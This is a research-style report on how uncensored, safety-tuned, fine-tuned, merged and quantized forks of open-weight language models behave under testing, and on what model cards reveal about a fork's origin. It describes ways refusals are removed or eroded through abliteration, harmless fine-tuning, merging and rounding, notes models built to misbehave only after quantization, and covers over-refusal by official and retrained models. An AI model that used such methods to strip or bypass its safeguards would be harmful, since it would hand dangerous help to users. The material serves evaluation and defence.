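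Woodward and Hadley would welcome permanent safeguards, and Hadley wants refusal built so deeply into a model that nobody can remove it without destroying the capability. But mistaken refusals would then be permanent too. A security analyst with a legitimate question would have no fork to turn to, and Hartford's complaint that companies choose everyone's values would be stronger. Withholding the weights has an even bigger drawback, since it prevents harmless forks as well as harmful ones.

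Some combinations are possible. Hadley thinks that developers, repositories and companies that run models for others all have duties, and a hub could ban stripped models while asking for provenance on everything else. But the hub would still have to decide what to do about the certified fork, and evidence about the file can't settle that question.

### The questions that divide them

Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how much inconvenience to honest users is acceptable. The rest depends on questions of fact and law:

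- Do labels predict behaviour? Hubs and users both rely on names and tags to recognise an uncensored or a safer fork. If the labels are wrong, a hub will remove the wrong files and users will trust the wrong ones.
- Can anyone check where a fork came from and whether it contains hidden behaviour? Verification before trust is only as good as the available checks.
- Does removal work? Copies of a popular fork remain under other accounts, and a takedown doesn't reach files that people have already downloaded.
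- How much harm do uncensored forks add to what people could already do with official models, search engines and their own skill? If the answer is very little, the case for restriction is weak even if removal works perfectly.
- Can developers prevent modification? If they can't, developer responsibility comes down to a choice between publishing a model that others will strip and not publishing it.
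- Whom can courts and regulators hold to account? The candidates are the developer, the producer, the repackager, the hub, the company that runs the model and the user, and several of them may be anonymous or in another country.

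## How uncensored forks behave when tested

In tests from 2025 and 2026, forks with labels such as "uncensored" answered far more dangerous requests on average than official models did. But the label seems to be a poor guide to how any particular fork will behave, since a few refused as often as the original and some had lost much of their ability to reason.

### Compliance on average

Sokhansanj counted safety-modified repositories and also tested 20 of the modified models and five official ones on the same 50 unsafe requests. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, drafted the requests, and Sokhansanj edited them by hand. Sokhansanj avoided the well-known public test sets because producers may have trained their forks on them. Some requests sought harmful instructions, stereotypes or misinformation. Others tried to persuade the model to ignore its rules, or asked for things that European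 or Chinese regulations forbid.

The modified models complied with an average of 80.0% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for the official models, counting partial answers as compliance. On harmful instructions, the official models almost never complied, while the modified ones did so more than 75% of the time. Compliance changed least for requests for biased content, so an uncensored fork may still refuse some requests.

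The 80% figure doesn't measure danger, because some requests were unsafe only by Chinese rules, such as one for praise of Taiwan's sovereignty. Official models often answered these too. Sokhansanj also compared forks and official models as groups, rather than each fork with its own parent, and the official models varied. One from DeepSeek complied with 39% of requests, while none of the others exceeded 18%.

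Size made little difference to compliance. A fork with 14 billion parameters ranked sixth of the twenty tested, ahead of several much larger ones. Twenty forks are too few to rule out a modest effect, especially since they differed in base model and method, but the results show that a fork small enough to run on a home computer can be as compliant as one five times its size.

The sample wasn't random either, since it favoured large and recent models within each family. The figures also changed after the September 2025 preprint, which gave Sokhansanj's averages as 74.1% and 18.8%. In January 2026 the journal published a two-page annotation to the article, which is worth checking before quoting exact numbers. The conclusion is the same whether the gap is 55 or 60 points.

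### Measuring refusal and drift

Evaluators who compare forks usually report the attack success rate, or compliance rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils. The first term comes from research on tricking models, although uncensored forks don't have to be tricked into complying.

The other number, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the fork has drifted from its base model. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. If P is the base model's set of probabilities and Q is the fork's, the divergence is

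D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

where the sum runs over every possible token x and ln is the natural logarithm. Identical models score zero. The score grows when the fork gives a low probability to tokens that the base model thought likely.

Suppose that only two tokens are possible, and the base model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1. For a fork that gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), which comes to 0.106 − 0.069, or about 0.037. Other forks would score as follows:

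| Fork's probability of "yes" | KL divergence from the base model |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.88 | 0.002 |
| 0.80 | 0.037 |
| 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 0.20 | 1.15 |

The comparisons described next calculate the divergence on harmless prompts, so the divergence measures side effects, not how many refusals a producer removed. They calculate it from only the first token of each reply, so a fork that begins normally and goes wrong three sentences later would still get a good score.

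### Twenty-three forks of one small model

In 2026 an evaluator who publishes on Hugging Face as DreamFast ran the same tests on Gemma 4 E4B, a small reasoning model from Google, and 23 of its popular or recent forks. The results were published as Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 E4B*. Abliterlitics is the evaluator's own software for comparing models. The evaluation is one community member's work, done on a single graphics card. In its favour, it lists its mistakes, including a set of KL scores that were wrong by a factor of 600 until the evaluator found the cause.

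The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a standard set of 400. The original Gemma fulfilled 30.8% of them, mostly because it supplied the text in all 100 requests for copyrighted material. It complied with 7.7% of the other 300.

The forks fulfilled between 30.8% and 100% of requests. The lowest-scoring fork fulfilled 123, the same number as the original model, even though its producer describes it as descended from an uncensored model.

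The most downloaded fork was one of the worst. It scored 66.0% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, which is 20.9 points below the original. Its divergence of 1.10 is close to the bottom row of the table above. It fulfilled 72.0% of the harmful requests, and only two of the 19 forks whose producers had tried to remove refusals fulfilled fewer. Some of its failures were not refusals, since 24 replies were empty and 39 ran until they hit the length limit.

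That damage isn't typical. Sixteen of the 23 forks scored slightly higher than the original on the mathematics test, by about two points at most, and several of those also fulfilled more than 95% of the harmful requests. Most people chose the damaged fork even though a more compliant one that was also better at arithmetic was available.

Abliterlitics reports 796,331 downloads for the broken fork and 55,337 for the runner-up. The ratio is about 14, not 36 as the report states. Sokhansanj points out that download counts don't equal users, because a program on a fresh cloud machine may download the file again each time it runs, but the gap is still too large to ignore. The evaluator attributes the fork's popularity to publicity, including a story that an AI agent had built it without help.

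Two forks published under different names had bit-for-bit identical weights, and another two were nearly identical. Abliterlitics lists four such "clusters", but the forks in the other two had only changed the same parts of the model, by different amounts. The identical forks scored 99.3% and 98.5% on HarmBench, so a difference of about a point between two forks doesn't show that they behave differently.

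### Twelve forks of a larger one

Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified* covers ten complete forks of a bigger Gemma model and two small add-on files that load on top of the original. Among the ten, compliance ranged from 45.8% to 89.8%, and losses on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, ranged from nothing to 22.4 points. Compliance, damage and drift did not rise together:

| Gemma 4 12B | Harmful requests fulfilled | MMLU-Pro | KL divergence |
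|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.0% | 50.0% | – |
| Most compliant fork | 89.8% | −5.6 points | 0.84 |
| Fork with the least drift | 72.5% | −0.2 points | 0.06 |
| Fork with the most drift | 67.0% | −22.4 points | 2.28 |
| Least compliant fork | 45.8% | −0.2 points | 0.19 |

A low divergence is therefore a fair sign that a fork still works, but it is little help in judging whether the fork refuses requests. The averages can also be misleading. For the fork with the most drift, the divergence on a typical prompt was only 0.58, but a minority of prompts with huge shifts raised the average to 2.28.

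A fork's overall compliance rate also doesn't show which topics it will answer questions about. The least compliant fork refused 82% of requests about chemical and biological harm but fulfilled 76% of those about cybercrime. Someone who tested it with a few questions about hacking could wrongly conclude that it no longer refused anything.

The most compliant fork had a different fault. On 24% of the mathematics problems, it repeated its reasoning until it reached the length limit, compared with 7.6% for the original. When it finished, it was right 88.0% of the time, almost the same as the original's 88.7%. Users would notice that it often hangs, but a benchmark score alone would make it look worse at arithmetic.

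The evaluator ran the two add-on files with a different reasoning setting, so their results shouldn't be ranked with the ten. That setting alone raised the original model's score from 18.8% to 33.5% by a cruder keyword count. The add-ons fulfilled 23.8% and 79.5% of the harmful requests. The first was meant to unlock only cybersecurity questions, and largely did. Their producer also publishes both edits already merged into complete models. The changes are so small that rounding to 16 bits removes most of them, and Abliterlitics expects the merged models to behave much like the original.

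Several forks in both sets didn't work as published. Seven in the first lacked part of the model, and six in the second had faulty configuration files. The evaluator repaired them before testing, so their scores reflect how they perform after repair, which is better than some users will have experienced.

The forks in each set share a base model, and the base matters too. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares newer models with their predecessors and finds that refusals remaining after abliteration rose steeply in some families and fell or barely changed in others.

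### Honesty, doubt and flattery

TruthfulQA consists of questions whose popular answer is wrong, such as whether juice fasts remove toxins from the body. All 35 entries in the two Gemma comparisons scored 0.3 to 17.2 points lower on it than their base model. The few entries with no refusals removed also scored slightly lower, so part of the drop may come simply from changing the weights.

Other models show the same pattern. A fork of Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 has about 216,000 downloads, and its producer calls it a "crude, proof-of-concept implementation". It stayed within a point of its base on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but lost 5.75 and 6.87 points on two versions of TruthfulQA. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports that a model abliterated for the study lost 7.1 points on TruthfulQA and at most one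 point on three other standard tests.

Nobody has established why abliterated models score lower on TruthfulQA. The signal that abliteration suppresses may also help a model reject popular falsehoods, or the edited model may simply be more agreeable. TruthfulQA is also a narrow test, since choosing a wrong answer from a list isn't the same as deceiving a user.

The court study also found that abliteration made summaries more honest in another way. Official models sometimes tone down the violent or sexual content of a case when they summarise it, which is a serious fault in a court document. This happened in 12.3% of the original model's summaries and 3.7% after abliteration. However, abliteration also raised the model's attack success rate on HarmBench from 14.5% to 55.5%. These results give some support both to Hartford's complaint that refusal training gets in the way of legitimate work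 and to the objection that removing it makes models comply with many more harmful requests.

A model can also decline a question because it doesn't know the answer. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked at whether this is connected with refusing on safety grounds. They found separate internal signals for the two in three models, but when they suppressed the "I don't know" signal, the models answered between 72% and 100% of harmful requests. These were temporary changes to official models, and they suppressed abstention, whereas abliteration suppresses refusal. The results therefore don't prove that uncensored forks bluff more, though they make it reasonable to test whether they do.

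There is less evidence on flattery. In NPR's report, Samuel Hunter describes abliterated models as cheering users on, but this is an impression, not a measurement. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) found that making models less sycophantic didn't reliably make them refuse more, and making them more sycophantic barely changed their refusals. A fork's refusal rate therefore can't replace a test of whether it flatters users.

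Abliteration also appears to affect behaviour with no obvious connection to refusing. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested whether models could detect a concept planted in their internal activity. Abliteration made all five models better at this, with peak gains between 14.6 and 58.2 points after accounting for false alarms.

### Forks that act

People increasingly run models as agents that make decisions and use software tools. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) tested whether removing a model's refusals also changes unrelated decisions. Two official models, one from Google and one from Alibaba, and an abliterated fork of each played the research director of an investment fund. Each week for 18 weeks, all four received identical briefings and predicted whether each of 60 Warsaw shares would rise or fall.

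The official models never refused in 10,800 decisions, so there were no refusals to remove. Yet the forks predicted a rise in share prices more often than the official models did, by 12.2 percentage points for Google's model and 7.4 for Alibaba's. When asked to criticise their own choice, both forks used fewer words expressing doubt. Stated confidence fell slightly in one fork and rose clearly in the other. None of the models had any skill at picking shares.

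The comparison is careful, since Fafuła ran each fork and its parent on the same text. But both forks came from one producer, and the study used only one task in one language. The optimism may be general and have little to do with finance.

One of the two forks also came with an outdated chat template, the file that arranges a conversation into the form a model expects. The outdated template garbled the instructions, a fault that an ordinary user would probably have blamed on the model. Fafuła therefore threw away the first run and repeated it with the official template.

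Defenders of uncensored forks most often cite security work as an area where refusals get in the way. In *Abliterated, but Better?*, Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026) tested official and abliterated versions of a DeepSeek and a GLM model on two sets of authorised hacking exercises. The DeepSeek fork solved three fewer tasks than the original in the first set of 78 and two more in the second set of 120, and both differences are within the range of chance. The GLM fork matched the original in the first set and solved 36 tasks to the original's 22 in the second.

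That last result is probably more than luck, but the researchers found no sign that the original model failed because it refused tasks. When GLM and an abliterated version of it were run through commercial hosting services, the original did better on the same 120 tasks. Zabihi and Pelaseyed work for an AI security company and ran each task once. They warn that "abliterated" is only the publisher's name for a file, which may differ from the original in more ways than the removal of refusals.

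Official models may refuse few harmful requests when they work as agents. According to *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), models declined fewer harmful tasks once they had tools, and fewer still when they had to use them. A large gap in refusal rates between a fork and its parent in a chat test could therefore shrink when both work as agents.

### Who grades the answers

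Twenty-four models answering 400 requests produce 9,600 replies, so evaluators use other AI models to grade them. Sokhansanj labelled 300 replies by hand and compared five AI graders with those labels. On whether a model had complied with the request, OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with the labels 99.7% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.3 only 68.3%. The labels were one person's judgement, but a grader that disagrees with them on nearly a third of replies could easily reverse a ranking of models.

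Counting keywords such as "I can't" takes less computation but is less accurate. In the 12B comparison, this method gave the most compliant fork a compliance score that was 13.3 points too low, which placed it third, and gave another fork a score that was 8.0 points too high. Abliterlitics used a single AI model, GLM-5.2, to produce its main scores.

Even with a good grader, the "refused" category often includes failed attempts to comply. In the 12B set, a reply that rambled or invented a song's lyrics counted as a refusal. One fork scored 78.0% overall because it fulfilled only 24 of the 100 copyright requests, but it complied with more than 90% of requests in every other category. Without the copyright requests, it scores 96% and the most compliant fork scores 97%, which shrinks the gap between them from nearly 12 points to about one.

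Repeating the grading doesn't catch mistakes that the grader makes both times. Zabihi and Pelaseyed had one AI model read excerpts from the official models' runs twice, and it found no refusals either time. They don't conclude that the runs contained no refusals, because the excerpts left out much of the text and both readings used the same model and instructions.

Attack success rates measure how often a fork complies with dangerous requests, but checking whether its answers are accurate and useful takes a different kind of test. Graders judge the text of an answer, and confident instructions may be wrong. A damaged fork that answers every dangerous question badly could therefore score higher than a sound one that refuses a tenth of them.

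## How safety-tuned, merged and quantized forks behave when tested

Retraining a model for safety generally works on the tests the fork's makers choose, but ordinary fine-tuning and heavy compression can unintentionally weaken refusals. Test results therefore only partly support what users expect. Users expect refusals to have changed in an uncensored fork and improved in a safety-tuned one, and they usually assume that a merge or quantized copy refuses as the original did.

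### Repairing DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, answered many dangerous requests but refused to discuss much of Chinese politics. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports unsafe-answer rates of more than 20% for the model alone and about 10% with the company's separate risk-control system. *R1dacted* (2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts that reliably triggered the model's censorship.

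A "safer" R1 could therefore say less or more than the original. Perplexity, an AI search company, retrained R1 to answer the political questions and called the result R1-1776. China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company, retrained R1 to fit a definition of safety that covers some political speech. Microsoft tried both to remove R1's political refusals and to reduce its harmful answers.

Microsoft trained its fork of R1 on 110,000 public examples of safe behaviour and justified refusals, plus about 350,000 of its own examples on topics where people had reported bias. According to the model card, *MAI DS R1*, Microsoft then tested the fork on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages about topics that R1 had blocked. The card says the fork "blocked 99.3%" of them, evidently meaning that it answered them, and that R1-1776 did equally well. On 320 HarmBench requests, the fork produced less harmful content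 than either R1 or R1-1776. It also matched R1 on general ability. The card lists no separate test of whether the fork refuses harmless requests.

Few people seem to use this fork. Its card showed 284 downloads in the previous month, and according to OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1* page, no company has served the model through that marketplace since 12 December 2025. The model has 671 billion parameters, far too many to run on a personal computer.

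The China Unicom team trained R1 and six smaller models that DeepSeek had derived from it on about 50,000 examples. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, report that refusals of risky questions rose from 60.5% to 68.9% on average and harmful answers fell from 2.8% to 1.3%. (Their text gives the rise in refusals as 18.39 points, but their figures make it 8.39.) Code scores fell by 0.3 to 4.1 points, while mathematics and science scores changed by −3.1 to +5.0 points. The team didn't test harmless questions, so some of the extra refusals may be mistaken.

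According to *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), the benchmark follows a Chinese government standard for AI services. On the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, the full R1 improved most at recognising incitement to separatism, by 72 points, though someone who wants frank answers about Taiwan might consider that a loss.

How unsafe R1 looked to begin with also depends on the test. The 2.8% is an average over all seven models, and the figures for the six smaller ones imply that R1's own rate of harmful answers on the Chinese benchmark was below 1%. Yet Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Cisco's Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania in which attacks on R1 succeeded with all 50 HarmBench prompts.

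One retraining project did check for over-refusal. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) reports that a retrained version of R1's 70-billion-parameter offshoot did better on safety tests and refused fewer harmless requests. Here too, the model's makers ran the tests.

R1-1776 is the exception, because outsiders tested it. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested the 70-billion-parameter version with a program that searches for subjects a model avoids and then checks whether the model refuses ordinary requests about them. At full precision, the fork answered questions about Chinese politics, as Perplexity said it would. An 8-bit copy refused questions on ten groups of topics that the full-precision model answered, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

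A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the full-precision model but was serving the 8-bit one to customers. The evaluation was sound for the model it covered, and Perplexity fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

Most fine-tuned forks make no claim about safety. Their producers wanted better code or a different writing style and assumed that refusals would survive.

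Fine-tuning makes the answers in the training data more likely. In a typical harmless dataset, every request gets a helpful answer, so the model is trained on thousands of examples of complying and none of refusing. Kaya notes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of a reply. A modest shift towards helpful openings can therefore be enough to prevent a refusal, because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue.

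*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites 2023 work by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, among others, for the finding that fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples can severely degrade a model's safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which school mathematics problems weakened a Llama model's safety. In those experiments, examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats did the most damage. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) summarises related work that identified harmless-looking examples by their resemblance to harmful data inside the model. A filter that screens training data for dangerous content would pass all of these examples.

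Those experiments used forks that researchers made themselves. The best recent measurement of forks that the public downloads comes from *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026), which compared fine-tuned models from Hugging Face with the official chat models they descend from. It used 15 public benchmarks and had three AI judges vote on each reply. The table shows some of the results for forks of small Llama and Qwen models, in percentage points. A minus sign means the fork did worse than the official model.

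| Fork | Safety on harmful requests | Acceptance of harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, trained for coding | −3.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| Llama, abliterated | −1.9 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| Qwen, trained for coding | −13.5 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| Qwen, trained to call software functions | +18.5 | −29.7 | −0.6 |
| Qwen, trained on harmful data | −2.7 | −18.6 | −5.9 |

A fork's stated purpose was a poor guide to its behaviour. The coding fork of Qwen lost five times as much safety as the fork trained on harmful data. The function-calling fork became much safer, but only by refusing far more requests of every kind.

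The Llama forks lost an average of 4.9 points of safety. That average includes the original Llama model before chat training, and without it the loss is about 3.1 points. The four Qwen forks gained an average of 0.7 points. Both families lost a little over 9 points of ability on average. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented forks and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so the averages don't describe a typical download. The models in the table also have fewer than 2 billion parameters, and larger ones may lose less.

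Image generators have the same weakness. *SPQR* (2025) found that harmless fine-tuning could bring back harmful output while image quality and prompt adherence stayed the same or improved. A producer who checked only those two measures would miss the safety problem.

Han and Takahashi also tried to repair the forks. They identified the internal signal that separates harmful from harmless requests in the official model, then strengthened it in the forks with a small add-on file, roughly the reverse of abliteration. This raised the Llama forks' safety by about 8.5 points, more than they had lost, with little change in over-refusal or ability. The Qwen forks also became safer, but with larger side effects. Neither result covers users who deliberately try to bypass the patch.

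The person who did the fine-tuning is in the best position to measure and repair such damage, according to *SafeTune* (2026), which describes a software library for doing so. Forks on a hub usually come from strangers and have no training records, and it is still an open question whether the library's repairs work on them.

### What a merge inherits

An equal merge of two forks averages their weights, so if a weight is 0.40 in the first fork and 0.60 in the second, it is 0.50 in the merge. If the merge takes 70% from the first fork, that weight is 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.46.

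Merging averages the parents' weights, but their behaviour doesn't average as smoothly. Suppose a model has a single weight and refuses a dangerous request whenever that weight is above zero. The safe parent has a weight of 0.9 and the uncensored parent −0.3. An equal merge has a weight of 0.3 and refuses. A merge with only 20% of the safe parent has a weight of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × (−0.3) = −0.06 and complies. Real refusals depend on many weights in many layers, so nobody can calculate from the proportions the point at which a merge stops refusing.

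When all the parent models are safe, the merge usually seems to be safe too. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged every possible pair of five task-specific Llama 2 models, at two model sizes. None of the merges complied with plainly worded harmful requests from the standard AdvBench set.

Merging a chat model with a less safe model makes it less safe. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merging two chat models, one from Google and one from Alibaba, each with its own version from before chat training, in proportions from 10% to 90%. Safety scores on a test of toxic language fell as the share of the earlier version rose, then levelled off near that version's own score. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed, staying between 60% and 62% for Alibaba's model.

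The same paper argues that such a merge adds no new risk, because anyone can already download the untuned model and the merge is at least as safe. The second reason is doubtful as a general rule. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, warns that merges may show unsafe behaviour that none of their parent models had, and that nobody can test every input. The argument also doesn't account for people who install a merge as an ordinary chat model and rely on its refusals.

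Neither experiment used an abliterated parent, although Lin and colleagues found hundreds of merges with an uncensored one. It is therefore unclear how much of an uncensored parent a merge can contain before it stops refusing, and the answer probably differs between models. Merging can also help restore refusals. *SafeMERGE* (2025) reports this effect from blending selected layers of a fine-tuned model with a safety-trained one, but warns that the result may inherit faults from either model.

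### How rounding works

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value on a short list. With 4 bits the list has 16 values, and with 8 bits it has 256. The software usually makes a separate list for each small group of weights, so that the values cover that group's range.

Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.75 to 0.75, and one of them is 0.31. With 4 bits, there are sixteen evenly spaced values 0.1 apart, and the nearest is 0.35, an error of 0.04. With 8 bits, there are 256 values about 0.006 apart, and the nearest is 0.3088, an error of about 0.001. The 4-bit error is more than thirty times larger, and every weight in the model has its own error.

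Some quantization methods round each weight independently. Others, such as AWQ and GPTQ, first run sample text through the model, then choose rounded values that change its calculations as little as possible. As a result, two 4-bit copies of the same model can have quite different errors.

### What compression does to refusals

Eight-bit copies mostly refuse harmful requests as often as their originals. Kaya compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with quantized copies and found no significant change in how often the 8-bit copies complied with such requests. In one test, 3% to 10% of prompts switched between harmful and harmless answers, but the switches cancelled out. Someone who compares only a handful of replies could easily mistake these switches for a change in the overall rate.

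Kaya found that quantizing to 4 bits changed two models in opposite directions. When the test started a harmful reply for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, the model continued it in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0% at full precision. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of prompts written to trick it, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had become more likely to refuse without getting better at recognising harm. The third model showed no significant change.

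Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. Random errors as large as the real rounding errors changed compliance in both directions, with an average change near zero. Reversing the real error tended to reverse the change, and halving it still made Llama 5.8 points less compliant, although a standard measure of text prediction hardly changed. The effect therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding in each file, which would explain why studies of 4-bit models so often disagree.

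In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested six models of up to about 7 billion parameters in a wider range of formats. The first six rows of the table are GGUF quantization levels. GGUF is the file format that repackagers favour.

| Format | Copies tested | Largest change in refusal rate, as scored by an AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 4 | 2.6 points |
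| 6-bit (Q6_K) | 6 | 1.8 points |
| 5-bit (Q5_K_M) | 6 | 2.7 points |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 6 | 2.7 points |
| 3-bit (Q3_K_S) | 6 | 8.2 points |
| 2-bit (Q2_K) | 6 | 16.4 points |
| 4-bit AWQ | 5 | 56.8 points |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 6 | 51.4 points |

Kadadekar also measured direct refusals separately, which gave somewhat different figures from the judge's. By this measure, refusals fell by 12 to 68 points in seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies, while the quality of ordinary text stayed about the same or improved. These copies are the most likely to mislead people, because a repackager who checked only that the model still wrote well would have published them. None of these cases changed category when a second AI judge relabelled the replies.

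Knowing the quantization method isn't enough to predict how a copy will behave either. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B refused over 20 points less often than the original. In Kaya's tests of the same model, the AWQ copy showed no significant change and the GPTQ copy complied slightly less. The two studies used different prompts and separately made files. Both found Q4_K_M, a 4-bit GGUF format, fairly stable, although Kadadekar rejected one of the six copies in that format.

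Results also depend on the model. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, found that a 4-bit method called QUIK was the safest of three for a Llama model and the least safe for one from Mistral. Five linguists rated the Llama model's answers to 1,067 risky questions and judged 7.4% unsafe at full precision, 7.8% with QUIK and 13.5% with a 2-bit method. A further 6.3% of the 2-bit answers were gibberish or repetition.

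Failures at 8 bits are rarer but can still matter. For example, Perplexity trained R1-1776 to stop refusing certain questions, and Rager and colleagues suggest that quantization brought back restrictions the training had removed. A fork that differs only slightly from its parent may be especially vulnerable, because rounding can erase a small change. Someone can also exploit rounding by building a model that misbehaves only after quantization.

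### Truthfulness, ability and faulty measurement

Rounding weights to 4 bits seems to do little harm to truthfulness. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, found no significant change on TruthfulQA in any of eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) reports that 4-bit models told simple true statements from false ones about as well as the originals did. At 2 bits, performance fell by up to 40% with one configuration, but another configuration of the same method avoided most of the loss.

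The evidence on ability is less clear. Abbas and colleagues asked models to choose between correct and invented answers. When quantized to 4 bits, three models improved significantly and three got worse. For one of them, the change on the same questions ranged from a gain of 9.8 points to a loss of 13.6, depending on how the researchers presented and scored the choices.

They found a similar problem in counts of refusals. A common keyword method detected only a third of the refusals that human annotators identified. It missed one model family's refusals because they contained a curly apostrophe where the keyword list had a straight one. Even an improved version overstated the effect of quantizing to 4 bits, recording a 4.7-point drop in refusals when the estimate based on human labels put the rise in harmful answers at 2.6 points.

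### What a safety claim should state

A user can test a producer's claim that a fork is safer, or as safe as before, only if the claim includes four details:

- **The base model, with its score on the same test.** A fork that complies with 5% of harmful requests may be better or worse than its parent.
- **The test set and how somebody scored it.** On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, Kharinaev and colleagues gave a Llama model and its abliterated fork the same average, 73.9%. When people read the two models' actual answers, they judged 7.4% and 37.0% unsafe. The test set should also include harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.
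- **The number of prompts.** A fork that complies with none of 50 harmful requests could still comply with nearly 6% of similar ones, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 320 requests, the figure drops to about 1%.
- **The exact file.** The claim should give the precision and format, and ideally a checksum, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. A repackager who converts the file to another format has to run the tests again.

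## What a model card says and how a fork's origin can be checked

Most of what a download page shows about a fork comes from its uploader. Hugging Face adds some counts and a malware scan, but it doesn't confirm that the fork descends from the model its uploader names. To get evidence of a fork's origin, users have to compare files, signatures, weights or answers. Since 2025 researchers have found ways to make some of these comparisons with little compute, though heavy retraining, merging and 4-bit rounding still limit what users can establish from them.

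### What the page shows

Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that the site builds much of a model's page from the labels in its card. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* only recommends a card, so some models have none.

| On the page | Where it comes from | What the site does |
|---|---|---|
| Account name | The uploader's choice | Lets one account hold a name at a time |
| Base model | The uploader's label | Links to it and infers whether the fork is a fine-tune, merge or quantized copy |
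| Licence and datasets | The uploader's labels | Displays them and lets users filter by them |
| Test results | The uploader's labels | Displays them |
| Tags | Mostly the uploader's labels | Adds a few automatically |
| Likes | Other users | Counts them |
| Downloads | Requests for files | Counts them |
| Scan result | A malware scanner | Scans every file when the repository changes |

An uploader can name any model as the base model, so the link to it isn't a verified record, though it can look like one. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, describe the label as "optional, unverified, and frequently absent". They cite earlier research that found more than 60% of models on Hugging Face name no parent. The site's scan doesn't help confirm a fork's origin because it looks for malware (Hugging Face, *Malware Scanning*).

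Download counts are a poor sign of trust. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain files, even one that only asks for a file's details. It also counts each GGUF file, so someone who copies a whole repository with ten compressed versions of a model can add ten downloads. The site doesn't remove repeat downloads by the same user, and according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, publishers have to pay for the logs needed to count unique downloaders. In a forum post, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a user who recorded the all-time totals every day reported that the totals sometimes went down.

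People also download a model before they know whether it works, so even an exact download count would measure interest rather than quality. In Abliterlitics' comparison of Gemma forks, the most downloaded fork was one of the most damaged.

### What uploaders leave out

*What's documented in AI?* (2024), a survey of about 32,000 model cards, found that uploaders described training more consistently than limitations or evaluation. More recent studies found much the same.

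Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 models with the most downloads on 11 January 2026. Nearly all (99.6%) had a card, and 85.0% stated a licence. A keyword search found safety-specific content in 75.2%, but that is a low bar. Many cards included a warning that the model might produce harmful content but didn't describe what had been tested. Only 21.2% of the models had an acceptable-use policy, which lists what users may not do.

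More popular models didn't have more thorough cards. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of safety keywords. The developer mattered far more. Meta and Google used these keywords more often than Alibaba's Qwen team did.

Documentation is thinner across Hugging Face as a whole. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) covers about 98,000 models. (A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a product.) The researchers' software found a licence for 73% of the models, training datasets for 39%, technical limitations for 17% and a safety risk assessment for 10%. It found an intended use for none of them, which is hard to believe because *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 cards and found that roughly 60% listed uses the model was not meant for. The low figures in the larger study therefore partly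 reflect what the software could recognise.

Many model cards have a section on risks that contains no real information about them. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) found that this was true of 8% of the 4,546 cards with such a section in a 2022 snapshot, and 85% of the 64,116 in a 2024 snapshot. The most likely explanation is that more uploaders were using templates that insert the heading and leave the text to be filled in later.

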